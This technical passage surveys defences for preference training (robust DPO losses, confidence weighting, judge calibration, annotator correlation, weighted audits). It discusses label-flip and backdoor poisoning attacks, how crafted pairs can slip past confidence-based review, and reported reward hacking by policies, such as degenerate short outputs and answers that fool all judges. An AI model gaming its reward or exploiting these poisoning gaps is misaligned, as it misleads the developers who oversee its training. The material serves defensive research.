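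By step 100, average responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. When the reward came from test cases, they averaged about 5,300. The models had stopped doing most of the reasoning that hard problems need. In the maths experiments, self-certainty had been one of the slowest rewards to degrade, so the safest measure of certainty may depend on the task.

Small datasets helped here too, but they didn't prevent the decline. When Jin and colleagues trained on only 279 programming problems, responses didn't collapse until around step 70. Accuracy with the self-certainty reward still fell from 16% to 10%.

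Certainty rose for correct and incorrect programs alike, which is the most important result for confidence weighting. The two groups' scores overlapped more after this training than after training with test cases, so certainty became a worse guide to correctness. If a developer used such scores to weight preference pairs, many wrong labels could gain weight without any improvement in the model's judgement. Standard CW-PO avoids this problem because its annotator is a separate model that stays fixed while the policy trains.

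Limiting the size of the reward only partly solves the problem. *Know When to Explore* (2025) reports that a certainty signal was prone to exploitation in early experiments, so the researchers rescaled it to between 0 and 1 within each group of responses. This stops a model from earning ever larger rewards by making its probabilities more extreme, but the most certain response in a group still gets the highest score, even if it is wrong.

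Stopping early may work better. Jin and colleagues gave models trained with the self-certainty reward 40 more steps of training with test cases. A model that switched after 50 steps reached 15.1%, close to the 15.4% from using test cases throughout, while one that switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0%. The delay mattered less with two of the other rewards. For example, with a reward for low uncertainty at each token, switching after 105 steps gave 14.8%, compared with 15.1% after 50.

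## Training losses that limit the effect of bad comparisons

Test cases can partly repair a model that has trained too long on its own certainty, but most preference data has nothing similar to check labels against. Developers can still change the training loss so that a bad comparison does less damage. These robust losses need no extra labels, and many need little more compute than ordinary DPO. But their designers mostly meant them to handle accidental mistakes, and a loss that does this well can make a deliberate attack more damaging.

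### Correcting for an overall flip rate

The simplest approach assumes that annotators flip a fraction ε of the labels at random. As before, ρ is the probability that the policy's DPO scores give to a label. The DPO loss for a pair is L = −log ρ, and the loss for the same pair with its label reversed is L′ = −log(1 − ρ). Conservative DPO and rDPO combine the two differently:

conservative DPO loss = (1 − ε)L + εL′

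rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO stops widening a pair's margin once ρ reaches 1 − ε. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduces the rDPO loss. If flips are random and ε is right, its terms for the wrong order cancel on average, leaving the loss that the true label would have given.

DPO weights each pair's gradient by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the probability the policy gives to the labelled preference. rDPO adds a constant to this weight, ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the assumed rate of flipped labels. The constant is 0.75 when ε = 0.3, and it doesn't shrink as the policy learns the pair. If labels are flipped at random, the extra weight makes up for the flipped ones. But if an attacker has flipped every label of a certain kind, it trains the policy harder toward the attacker's labels.

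The constant also matters for CW-PO, which scored well when combined with rDPO at ε = 0.1. At that setting the constant is 0.125, so a crafted pair with a confidence weight of 0.964 keeps a strength of at least 0.12 no matter how well the policy has learned it.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own flip probability instead of using a single rate. A pair with a probability of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% the loss can reverse the label. According to Luo and colleagues, the method estimates these probabilities from features of the data, and its guarantee holds only if the model used to estimate them is correct.

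### Preparing for a different mix of data

Other losses prepare the policy for data that differs from the training set. Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robust DPO, replaces the average loss with

−b × log(average of e^(−L/b))

where b is a temperature. With b = 1, each pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to e^(−L), which is simply ρ. A label to which the policy gives 90% therefore gets nine times the weight of a label to which it gives 10%.

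*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* points out that this formula is a soft minimum. It gives more weight to pairs with low loss, whereas training for the worst case would give more weight to pairs with high loss. The weights suppress mislabelled pairs that have high loss, but they also suppress hard pairs with correct labels and give more weight to any crafted pair that is easy to learn.

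*TPO* combines three protections. The one against wrong labels adds a charge for large margins:

loss = L + κ × max(M, 0)

Here M is the policy's DPO margin in favour of the label, and κ is the largest chance of a flipped label that the developer wants to guard against. The loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − κ)/κ), which is about 2.9 for κ = 0.05. Since L′ − L equals M, the loss matches that of conservative DPO when the policy agrees with the label and that of ordinary DPO when it doesn't.

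Of the other two protections, one makes small adversarial changes to the numbers that represent each prompt, and the other shifts weight towards groups of prompts with high loss. In one test, the researchers sorted an emotion dataset into six groups and changed the groups' proportions between training and testing. With a Qwen policy of half a billion parameters, accuracy on the worst group was 81.7% with TPO and 76.2% with DPO. The changes to prompts alone reached 80.4%. Group weights alone reached only 76.8%, though they seem the natural remedy for a skewed mix of topics.

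### Giving outliers less influence

In this setting, an outlier is a pair whose label the policy strongly contradicts. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) introduces Hölder-DPO, a loss that makes a pair's influence fall back towards zero as the contradiction becomes extreme. The method also identifies likely mislabelled pairs without a clean validation set. It revealed substantial noise in HH-RLHF, and removing the pairs it flagged improved the results of other training methods too.

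*ROPO* (2024) alternates between training the policy with a loss that shrinks the gradients of highly uncertain pairs and filtering out pairs according to their training loss. It also adds new data by rejection sampling to recover some of the information in the discarded pairs.

Both methods depend on bad pairs being distinguishable from good ones. But in Pathmanathan and colleagues' backdoor experiment, removing the pairs with the highest loss left most of the poisoned pairs in the data, because the policy had already learned them.

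### Reducing the weight of easy pairs

CW-PO gives the most weight to pairs with a large margin. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues for nearly the opposite, on the grounds that a policy overfits easy pairs and learns too little from hard ones. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference pairs. If h is the reward model's margin in favour of the human label, the pair's weight is

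weight = σ(c × h) / σ(h)

The number c is above 1 when the margin is smaller than a chosen threshold and below 1 when it is larger. If the reward model contradicts the label by more than the threshold, the weight is 1.

The reduction for easy pairs is limited. When h is positive, σ(c × h) is at least one half, so the weight can't fall below one half. With h = 4 and c = 0.5, the weight is 0.90.

Rho tested the two halves of the rule separately on TL;DR, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and a language model as judge. Raising the weight of hard pairs produced most of the gain. On its own, it gave a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 80% to 83% against the starting model, compared with 42% to 45% for DPO. Lowering the weight of easy pairs alone gave 48% to 52%. The full method roughly tied with raising the weight of hard pairs alone at most sampling temperatures, and beat it by 5.2 points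 when the policy always chose the most likely token.

This seems to conflict with the evidence for CW-PO, which gives hard pairs less weight. One difference is that MADPO keeps the human labels. With c = 4, a pair gets a weight of 1.34 if the reward model scores the human-preferred response higher by a margin of 1, but 0.07 if it scores the other response higher by the same margin. So among hard pairs, MADPO gives most of the weight to those where the reward model agrees with the label and very little to the rest, which is close to relabelling the hard pairs.

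MADPO's only test with hostile labels doesn't show whether it resists them. Rho inverted the labels of large-margin pairs making up 30% of the data and found that the gradients stayed close in size to DPO's, but didn't measure what the policy learned from the inverted labels. MADPO's formula gives those pairs full weight.

### A reliability weight for every pair

RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, estimates the reliability of each label while the policy trains. Let m = 2ρ − 1 be the agreement between policy and label, which runs from −1 for confident contradiction to 1 for confident agreement. With a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, the probability of seeing the label is

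P(label) = 1/2 + (w − 1/2) × m

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 1/2 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the label.

With a free weight for every pair, the model could explain away any label it disliked. RW-DPO therefore charges a penalty for distrust, which depends on u = −log w:

penalty = λu − u²/(2a) while u is at most aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

The penalty for distrusting a comparison is steepest at the start, where its slope is λ. The slope falls to zero at the saturation weight, w = e^(−aλ). The steep start keeps most weights at exactly 1, and the flat end allows a full reversal when the evidence is strong.

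Training alternates between the weights and the policy. It begins with ordinary DPO, because the weights need a policy that has learned something. RW-DPO then calculates each pair's agreement, after dividing the margins by a robust measure of their spread. Without this step, margins would grow during training and the method would distrust more and more pairs. If k is the current slope of the penalty, the new weight is

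w = 1 if m is zero or positive

w = the smaller of 1 and k(1 − m) / (2|m|(1 + k)) if m is negative

Once the slope has fallen to zero, any pair with negative agreement gets a weight of 0.

Suppose the penalty's slope on the first pass is 1.718, which makes RW-DPO start to distrust a label when the policy contradicts it by more than one standard deviation. For a pair with an agreement of −0.8,

w = 1.718 × 1.8 / (2 × 0.8 × 2.718) = 0.71

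The weight works inside the probability instead of multiplying the loss, so a weight of 0.71 has a larger effect than it seems to. If the margins need no rescaling, it cuts the pair's push on the policy from 0.90 to 0.11. If the agreement stays at −0.8, the pair's weight then settles at about 0.69 with a saturation weight of 0.005, but falls to zero with a saturation weight of 0.3, which reverses the label.

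A pair with an agreement of +0.8 keeps a weight of 1, so a crafted pair that the policy already agrees with has as much influence as it would in DPO. If a developer also multiplied the loss by a confidence weight, RW-DPO would not reduce the pair's influence. This applies to correct labels with a bundled trait and to false labels that the policy learns during the initial DPO phase.

### Results with flipped labels

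Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs after randomly flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. A reward model then compared the policy's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO policy trained on the unflipped labels. The table gives the win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. A win rate of 50 means the policy did as well as DPO trained on the unflipped labels. Conservative DPO and rDPO had the advantage of using the true flip rate. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, uses each pair's margin to estimate whether the label is correct, the label is flipped or the pair is a tie.

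| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | not run | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | not run | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did no worse as the flip rate rose, but it is unclear whether this was because they found the bad labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the clean ones. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections targeted flipped pairs no better than chance.

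The methods also rank differently by how often the policy picks the preferred response in clean test pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO's policy did so in 61.2% of pairs, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for conservative DPO. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so some of their advantage in win rate may come from a general change in how strongly the policy trains.

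In simulations with a linear model, the researchers knew which labels were wrong and could vary the kind of error. When only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped pairs and under 1% of the clean ones. A much simpler method that discards the worst-fitting pairs did about as well.

In the simulation closest to a deliberate attack, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO's estimate of the preference direction was off by 16 degrees, RW-DPO's by 14, and an estimate from the correct labels by 9. With 40% flipped, both methods were off by almost 60 degrees. A possible reason, based on the paper's theory, is that when flips make the labels fit a different scoring rule, the initial DPO phase moves the policy towards that rule, and the flipped labels then agree with the policy.

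### What one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues also derive a limit that applies to every method. Suppose that a pair's true margin d is known exactly and that the label is equally likely to be flipped or unflipped. Anyone who must decide which from a single label will be wrong at least this often:

error = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The error is 27% for a margin of 1 and 4.7% for a margin of 3. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of about log n, or roughly 10 for 20,000 pairs, and few real comparisons are that clear.

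Flips are also usually rarer than this calculation assumes. Suppose that 10% of labels are flipped and a pair's true margin is 1. Honest annotators would contradict the true preference on 27% of such pairs, so a label that contradicts it has only a 23% chance of having been flipped. With a margin of 5, the chance is 94%. An attacker who flips pairs with small margins is therefore very hard to detect from the labels alone, although confidence weighting would give many of those pairs little influence.

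### Random flips are the easier test

Most of these results come from random flips, but an attacker would choose which labels to flip. The October 2026 paper on label-flip attacks compares both cases and proposes a defence called Trim-K, developed by the same researchers who wrote the algorithms for finding efficient sets of flips. In their log-linear model, each flip changes the gradient by a fixed vector, so a defender can rank all the pairs by how much a flip could matter and drop the top K without knowing which labels are wrong. A softer version reduces the weight of those pairs instead.

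The researchers used 160,000 pairs from SHP and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They flipped labels at random, on the pairs where a flip has the largest impact, or in a targeted way intended to move the policy opposite to honest training. The table shows how far each policy was from a DPO policy trained on clean data, measured by KL divergence, so lower is better. Regularization is an added penalty for moving away from the reference model. KLDPO is an existing method that gives more weight to pairs with high loss.

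| Loss | No attack | Random flips | Largest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with regularization | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with regularization | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

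rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, where it ended up almost four times as far from the clean policy as DPO with no defence. A test with random flips alone would have recommended it.

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. The targeted attack chose pairs by the direction of their effect rather than its size, and Trim-K dropped only 42% of the pairs that attack flipped. KLDPO's results changed little from one attack to another, but its policy was about as far from the clean policy even without an attack. Regularization has a similar drawback. In further tests with smaller attacks, that drawback could outweigh the benefit.

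Trim-K also needs an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, and its guarantee fails if the true number is higher. It protects only against changed labels, so a supplier who writes the text could keep crafted pairs just below the cut-off.

*TPO* reports the same kind of reversal with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. rDPO had the highest accuracy when the researchers flipped labels at random. When they instead flipped the pairs with the largest reward-model margins, Dr. DPO did well at low poisoning rates and TPO beat all the other methods at higher ones. TPO may have done better there because it penalizes large margins, which stops the policy from becoming very confident in any label. Every method still lost accuracy as the poisoning rate rose.

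The flips chosen by margin are the more relevant test for confidence weighting, because they put wrong labels on the pairs that a reward model scores furthest apart. However, as with the DPO backdoor, an uncorrupted CW-PO annotator would probably restore many of the correct labels.

### Why weights stay fixed during an update

In CW-PO the weights come from a separate annotator, so the policy can't change them. Several robust losses calculate weights from the policy itself, which creates a loophole. If a weight w multiplies a loss L and both depend on the policy, the gradient has two parts:

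gradient of (w × L) = w × (gradient of L) + L × (gradient of w)

The first part trains the policy on the pair. The second part lets training reduce the total loss by shrinking the weight, whether or not the policy has learned anything.

Suppose a pair's loss is −ln ρ and its weight is ρ. At ρ = 0.2, the weighted loss is 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.32. If ρ drops to 0.1, the weighted loss falls to 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23, so training can reduce the loss by moving the policy further from the label. This happens whenever ρ is below 0.37. If the weight were held at 0.2, the same drop in ρ would raise the weighted loss to 0.46, so training would push ρ up.

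Programmers prevent this by detaching the weight, which means treating it as a constant when calculating the gradient. RW-DPO does this when it updates the policy, TPO does it with its group weights, and the version of KLDPO in the attack experiments does it too. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) calculate weights from the policy before a phase of training and keep them fixed throughout it. Dr. DPO doesn't need to detach its weights, because they appear only when the loss is differentiated.

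Detaching the weights closes the loophole only within a single update. If the developer recalculates them afterwards, the policy can still affect them by changing its own confidence. With a weight of ρ, for example, each pair the policy learns gains weight in the next round.

### What a weight cap costs

The most direct way to limit a crafted pair's effect is to cap confidence weights. In the earlier example, each honest pair had a weight of 0.245 and each crafted pair had a weight of 0.964, so the crafted pairs held 3.8% of the total weight despite being 1% of the data. A cap of 0.5 would reduce their share to 2.0% without changing the honest pairs' weights.

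Caps already appear in related methods. The KLDPO weights in the attack experiments couldn't exceed ten, and Zhu and colleagues describe Winsorized DPO, which reweights pairs to limit the influence of outliers. None of the experiments tests a cap on confidence weights against crafted pairs.

When confident labels are mostly right, capping their weight gives wrong labels a larger share of the total. In the earlier dataset, a calibrated annotator labels 95% of the easy half and 60% of the contested half correctly, with weights of 0.9 and 0.2. Wrong labels make up 11% of the total weight. A cap of 0.5 raises this to 15%, because it reduces only the weight of the more accurate half. Without any weighting, the share would be 22.5%.

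The cap also achieves less in this dataset. If 1% of the pairs were crafted, the cap would only reduce their share of the weight from 1.7% to 1.4%, since honest pairs already have high weights. The cap still makes the mix of topics more even, lowering the easy half's share from 82% to 71%. A cap is therefore most useful when the annotator is unsure about most honest pairs.

The experiments give only a rough idea of how much these limits harm training. In Afzali and colleagues' comparison, plain σ(m), which never gives one pair more than twice the weight of another, scored 3.3 points lower than the CW-PO formula. But σ(m) narrows the range by raising low weights, whereas a cap lowers high ones. In the Trim-K experiments, removing the 30% of clean pairs with the largest potential impact moved the policy by 0.018, less than half the effect of random flips on DPO. Reducing their weight instead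 moved it by only 0.007.

### Which failures each loss addresses

The losses above rely on signs of a false label, such as a high loss or a disagreement with the policy. A correct label with a bundled trait shows neither sign. A skewed mix may not show them either, unless the neglected topics have higher losses. In the table, "tested" means there was an experiment or simulation, and "inferred" means the answer follows from the formula. None of these tests used confidence weights.

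| Defence | False label | Bundled trait | Skewed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | Tested: worse than DPO with random flips | Inferred: limits the margin but keeps the trait | Inferred: little effect |
| rDPO | Tested: helps with random flips, harmful with targeted ones | Inferred: keeps pushing after the trait is learned | Inferred: little effect |
| Dr. DPO | Tested: good with a few margin-chosen flips, harmful with targeted ones | Inferred: may worsen it by favouring easy pairs | Inferred: may worsen it by favouring easy pairs |
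| TPO | Tested: best with many margin-chosen flips | Inferred: limits the margin but keeps the trait | Tested: helps, but little of the gain comes from group weights |
| Hölder-DPO | Tested: finds mislabelled pairs | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect |
| ROPO | Tested: below PLC-DPO with random flips | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: may discard hard topics |
| MADPO | Inferred: full weight for labels that the reward model strongly contradicts | Inferred: small reduction on easy pairs | Inferred: shifts weight towards hard pairs |
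| RW-DPO | Tested: helps with random flips, less with flips tied to a feature | Inferred: no effect once the policy agrees | Inferred: no effect |
| Trim-K | Tested: helps with largest-impact flips, needs regularization for targeted ones | Inferred: helps only if the pairs have high impact | Inferred: may remove whole kinds of pair |
| Cap on confidence weights | Inferred: limits the weight share | Inferred: limits the weight share but keeps the trait | Inferred: makes the mix more even |

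## Checking confidence against independent evidence

Robust losses and weight caps change how much a comparison counts, but they add no evidence about whether its label is right. That evidence has to come from a source other than the annotator, such as new human labels, other models or the features inside a reward model. The new source helps only if it doesn't share the annotator's mistake.

### How accurate judges' confidence is

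Besides the expected calibration error, researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. For a label with 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if the label is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier score is useful because a worthless judge can have no calibration error. A judge that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has zero calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.25, the same as for a coin flip.

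*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs each contain one correct response and one that is subtly wrong. The paper measured confidence in three ways: asking the judge to state it as a number, asking for a verdict ten times and counting how often the most common one came up, and reading the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. The table shows the calibration error of three judges in percentage points.

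| Judge | Accuracy | Stated number | Ten verdicts | Verdict probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77–85% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50–51% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |

If GPT-4.1 was overconfident throughout, its verdict probabilities averaged about 98%. The CW-PO formula would turn that into an average weight of 0.96, whereas a calibrated judge with the same accuracy would average 0.27. Weights close to 1 on nearly every pair do almost nothing to separate good labels from bad ones. The true gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller, because the scoring probably didn't count every correct pick. Some weaker judges scored below 30% on a choice between two responses, where guessing would score about 50%.

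Newer models are still miscalibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Both studies had models answer questions instead of comparing responses, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. Thies and colleagues found that better calibrated reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark also tended to be more accurate, but with exceptions.

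Developers can correct ordinary overconfidence if they have trustworthy labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a study of how to assess human annotators, describes one method. It sorts a preference model's predictions into groups by confidence, then replaces the confidence in each group with the share of labels that were right. The study used half of each dataset for this correction.

### Why calibration does not carry over to new data

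A correction of this kind holds for data similar to the data it was fitted to. In the main experiment of *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) corrected judges' confidence in one subject, such as mathematics, and tested the result in another, such as summarization, across 448 combinations of judge and subjects. Platt scaling, a common correction and the kind of rescaling *WildReward* used on its margins, worsened the Brier score in 34% of the combinations. Fitting it to 16 labels from the new subject reduced this to 12%. A simpler correction with one fitted number worsened it in 13% of cases with labels from the old subject and 9% with labels from the new one.

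Without new labels, no correction is guaranteed to work. Suppose a judge gives every response in a new batch the same score, and either 25% or 75% of its verdicts are right. The unlabelled data look identical in both cases, so any procedure must produce the same confidence for both and will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them.

Afrin and Shihab did not consider an attacker, who can choose which of the two cases is true. Sixteen fresh labels wouldn't help much either, because if 1% of the pairs are crafted, a random sample of 16 has only a 15% chance of including any.

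*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests automatic safety judges on outputs from deliberate attacks. The researchers used five methods to get harmful answers from four chatbots, ranging from asking directly to automated searches for prompts that work. They kept the answers that one judge had flagged as harmful and had people rate 6,642 of them; the raters considered only 1,437 harmful. On a set of answers that was half harmful and half harmless, four other judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip.

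Adjusting the judges' confidence would not have helped. For one judge and one chatbot, the probability that the judge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack. Afrin and Shihab point out that rescaling scores without changing their order does not change this probability. If a judge can't rank the answers, the only calibrated confidence on a balanced set is about 50%, which would give every label a CW-PO weight near zero.

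Some attacks seemed successful mainly because they found answers that the judge wrongly rated as harmful. One of them, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt and keeps the answer that the judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest apparent success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The supplier with 16 drafts runs a smaller version of the same search.

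The test was unusually hard because one judge had already flagged every answer. It also measured accuracy and ranking, not the gap between confidence and accuracy. But it shows that good results on ordinary data can disappear when someone searches for outputs that a judge will flag.

### When several annotators share an error

Additional annotators can expose a mistake if they disagree with the first. Suppose one annotator gives a crafted label 98% confidence and two others give it 45%. The average is 63%, so the CW-PO weight drops from 0.96 to about 0.25. If all three make the same mistake with 98% confidence, the weight stays at 0.96.

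Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information a group loses when its members' errors are related. If n judges have an average error correlation of c, they are worth roughly

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With no correlation the result is n, and with perfect correlation it is 1. However many judges a developer adds, the number can't exceed 1/c.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to several groups of judges, including some of the newest models.

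| Study and judges | Number | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families, language inference | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain: six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models in the third row were right on 91% to 93% of the preference pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies did little to prevent this. Frontier models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

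Unanimous agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A developer who treated unanimity as certainty would give those labels a weight of 1, but their accuracy justifies only 0.82. People also disagree on some of the items, so not every "error" is a clear mistake. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

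Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. The errors of a frontier model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority was right on only 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from the table. A developer looking for confident mistakes might still prefer the mixed group, for the same reason that CONCERT pairs data selectors whose rankings differ.

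Measuring the correlation does not by itself show that a group is safe. Hossain and colleagues simulated a subgroup of judges failing together by changing the reference labels on up to 20% of pairs, which made the majority verdict count as wrong on nearly all of those pairs. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The judges therefore looked more independent even though their majority verdicts had become less reliable. Counting support only from judges outside the vulnerable subgroup helped, but a developer needs trusted labels or a known bias to identify that subgroup.

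### Ensembles of reward models

The same problem appears when a policy trains against several reward models at once (an ensemble). In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each task and model size from five separately pretrained models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when one was used to pick the best of many responses, the others scored its picks lower than it did. The gap was much larger when the other reward models were built from a different pretrained model.

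Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining reduced reward hacking more than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated it, because all the members shared some errors. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and chatbots overused formulaic answer formats.

A CW-PO developer could follow this approach by using annotators from different model families, such as OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. However, both would learn from the same seed set, including any poisoned examples in it. The keyword experiment by Hahm and colleagues illustrates the risk. After training on the tampered data, WARM, which averages several reward models, preferred the response that mentioned "AI" in 96.8% of matched pairs, the strongest bias among the three modified reward models they tested.

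*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result. A policy trained on grade-school maths problems received the average verdict of four models as its reward. The four were the policy itself and three models that stayed fixed during training. The reward was steadier than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had apparently found answers that all four models rated highly.

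Disagreement within an ensemble may be a poor guide to which labels need checking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that selecting cases by disagreement did not help, and notes that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that it was no better than selecting them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models were too alike because they all came from one language model. Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026).

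### Sending uncertain labels to people

Many systems accept a judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. Tian and colleagues recommend this, as does *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), because it reserves expensive human time for decisions where the judge is close to guessing. This makes sense for honest mistakes, but it means a confidently wrong label never reaches a person.

The rule can fail completely, as in the worked example for weight shares, which had 9,900 honest pairs with a margin of 0.5 and 100 crafted pairs with a margin of 4. The honest labels have 62% confidence and the crafted ones 98%. If the developer sent every label with less than 75% confidence to a person, people would review all the honest pairs and none of the crafted ones.

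Human review can still dilute the attack. If people check 1,000 of the honest pairs and the developer gives those labels full weight, the crafted pairs' share of the total weight falls from 3.8% to 2.9%. That is a small reduction for 1,000 reviews, although the better labels are also useful in their own right.

Some versions of the rule come with provable guarantees about agreement with people. Kohli describes one, Trust or Escalate, a 2025 framework by Jung and colleagues that uses a single model's confidence to decide when to ask a person. But these guarantees are about the average label, so they offer little protection against a small group of crafted ones. Even if at least 90% of the accepted labels match human judgement, 1% of them could be crafted and all wrong.

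### Sampling pairs in proportion to their weight

A better use of reviewers is to have them check the pairs with the most influence. The developer draws pairs at random, with each pair's chance of selection proportional to its confidence weight. If the crafted pairs hold a share s of the total weight, each draw has probability s of landing on one, and the chance that n draws include at least one is

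1 − (1 − s)^n

If crafted pairs hold 3.8% of the total weight, the probability that 100 weighted draws include at least one is 1 − 0.962^100, or about 98%. If every pair were equally likely to be drawn, the probability would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A developer would need 78 weighted draws or 299 uniform ones to reach 95%.

The reviewer must also recognize the problem. If they notice it in only a fraction d of the crafted pairs they see, s × d replaces s in the formula. The table uses the same margins as before and assumes 100 draws.

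| Crafted pairs in the dataset | At least one drawn, uniform | At least one drawn, by weight | At least one recognized, by weight, if d is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 32% | 4% |
| 1% | 63% | 98% | 32% |
| 5% | 99% | nearly 100% | 82% |

An attacker can make crafted pairs less likely to be drawn for this kind of audit by aiming for smaller margins, but those pairs then carry less weight in training. The audit also doesn't require knowing the attack in advance, unlike a test that uses a list of strings known to fool a judge.

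A wrong label may be an ordinary annotator error rather than an attack, though. In the worked example, the annotator is right about only 62% of the honest pairs. Of 100 weighted draws, about 96 would be honest pairs, and 36 of those would have wrong labels, mixed in with the four or so crafted pairs. The crafted pairs stand out because their labels are both confident and wrong, and a calibrated annotator should be wrong on fewer than 2% of labels with a margin of 4. Reviewers should compare error rates at each level of confidence and look for anything the confident errors have in common, including the supplier.

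The reviewer's judgement must also be independent. People accepted more wrong answers after Wen and colleagues trained a model for human approval, so an audit needs reviewers with more time or better evidence than the original annotators had. Reviewers who see the annotator's verdict first may also tend to agree with it.

Unwanted traits are even harder to detect when they are bundled with better responses. If the better response in a pair also praises a brand, a careful reviewer will agree with the label and move on. Four such pairs in a sample of 100 may not look like a pattern, especially if the praise is mild. Reviewers would have to check how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones across the whole sample, as well as whether each label is right.

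*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of why a reward model scores one response above another, then tests them with altered versions of the responses. The researchers examined 50 pairs scored by one reward model and identified six features that a policy might exploit. They then added such features to rejected responses without improving their substance. Training on the resulting pairs made three reward models more resistant to such biases and mostly preserved their general ability.

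Testing a reward model's preferences can miss a feature that training on the data will still spread. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, external reward models penalized the keyword but still amplified it. A developer therefore also needs to count how often each feature appears in chosen and rejected responses.

### Finding suspect pairs inside the reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a reward model's internal activity, instead of its scores, to look for suspect preference pairs. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the reward model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set, here at most 64 out of 16,384. Many such features correspond to something a person can name, such as a refusal or discriminatory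 content.

For each feature, let A be its total activity over all the chosen responses and B its total over all the rejected ones. The researchers computed

contrast = (A − B) / (A + B + K)

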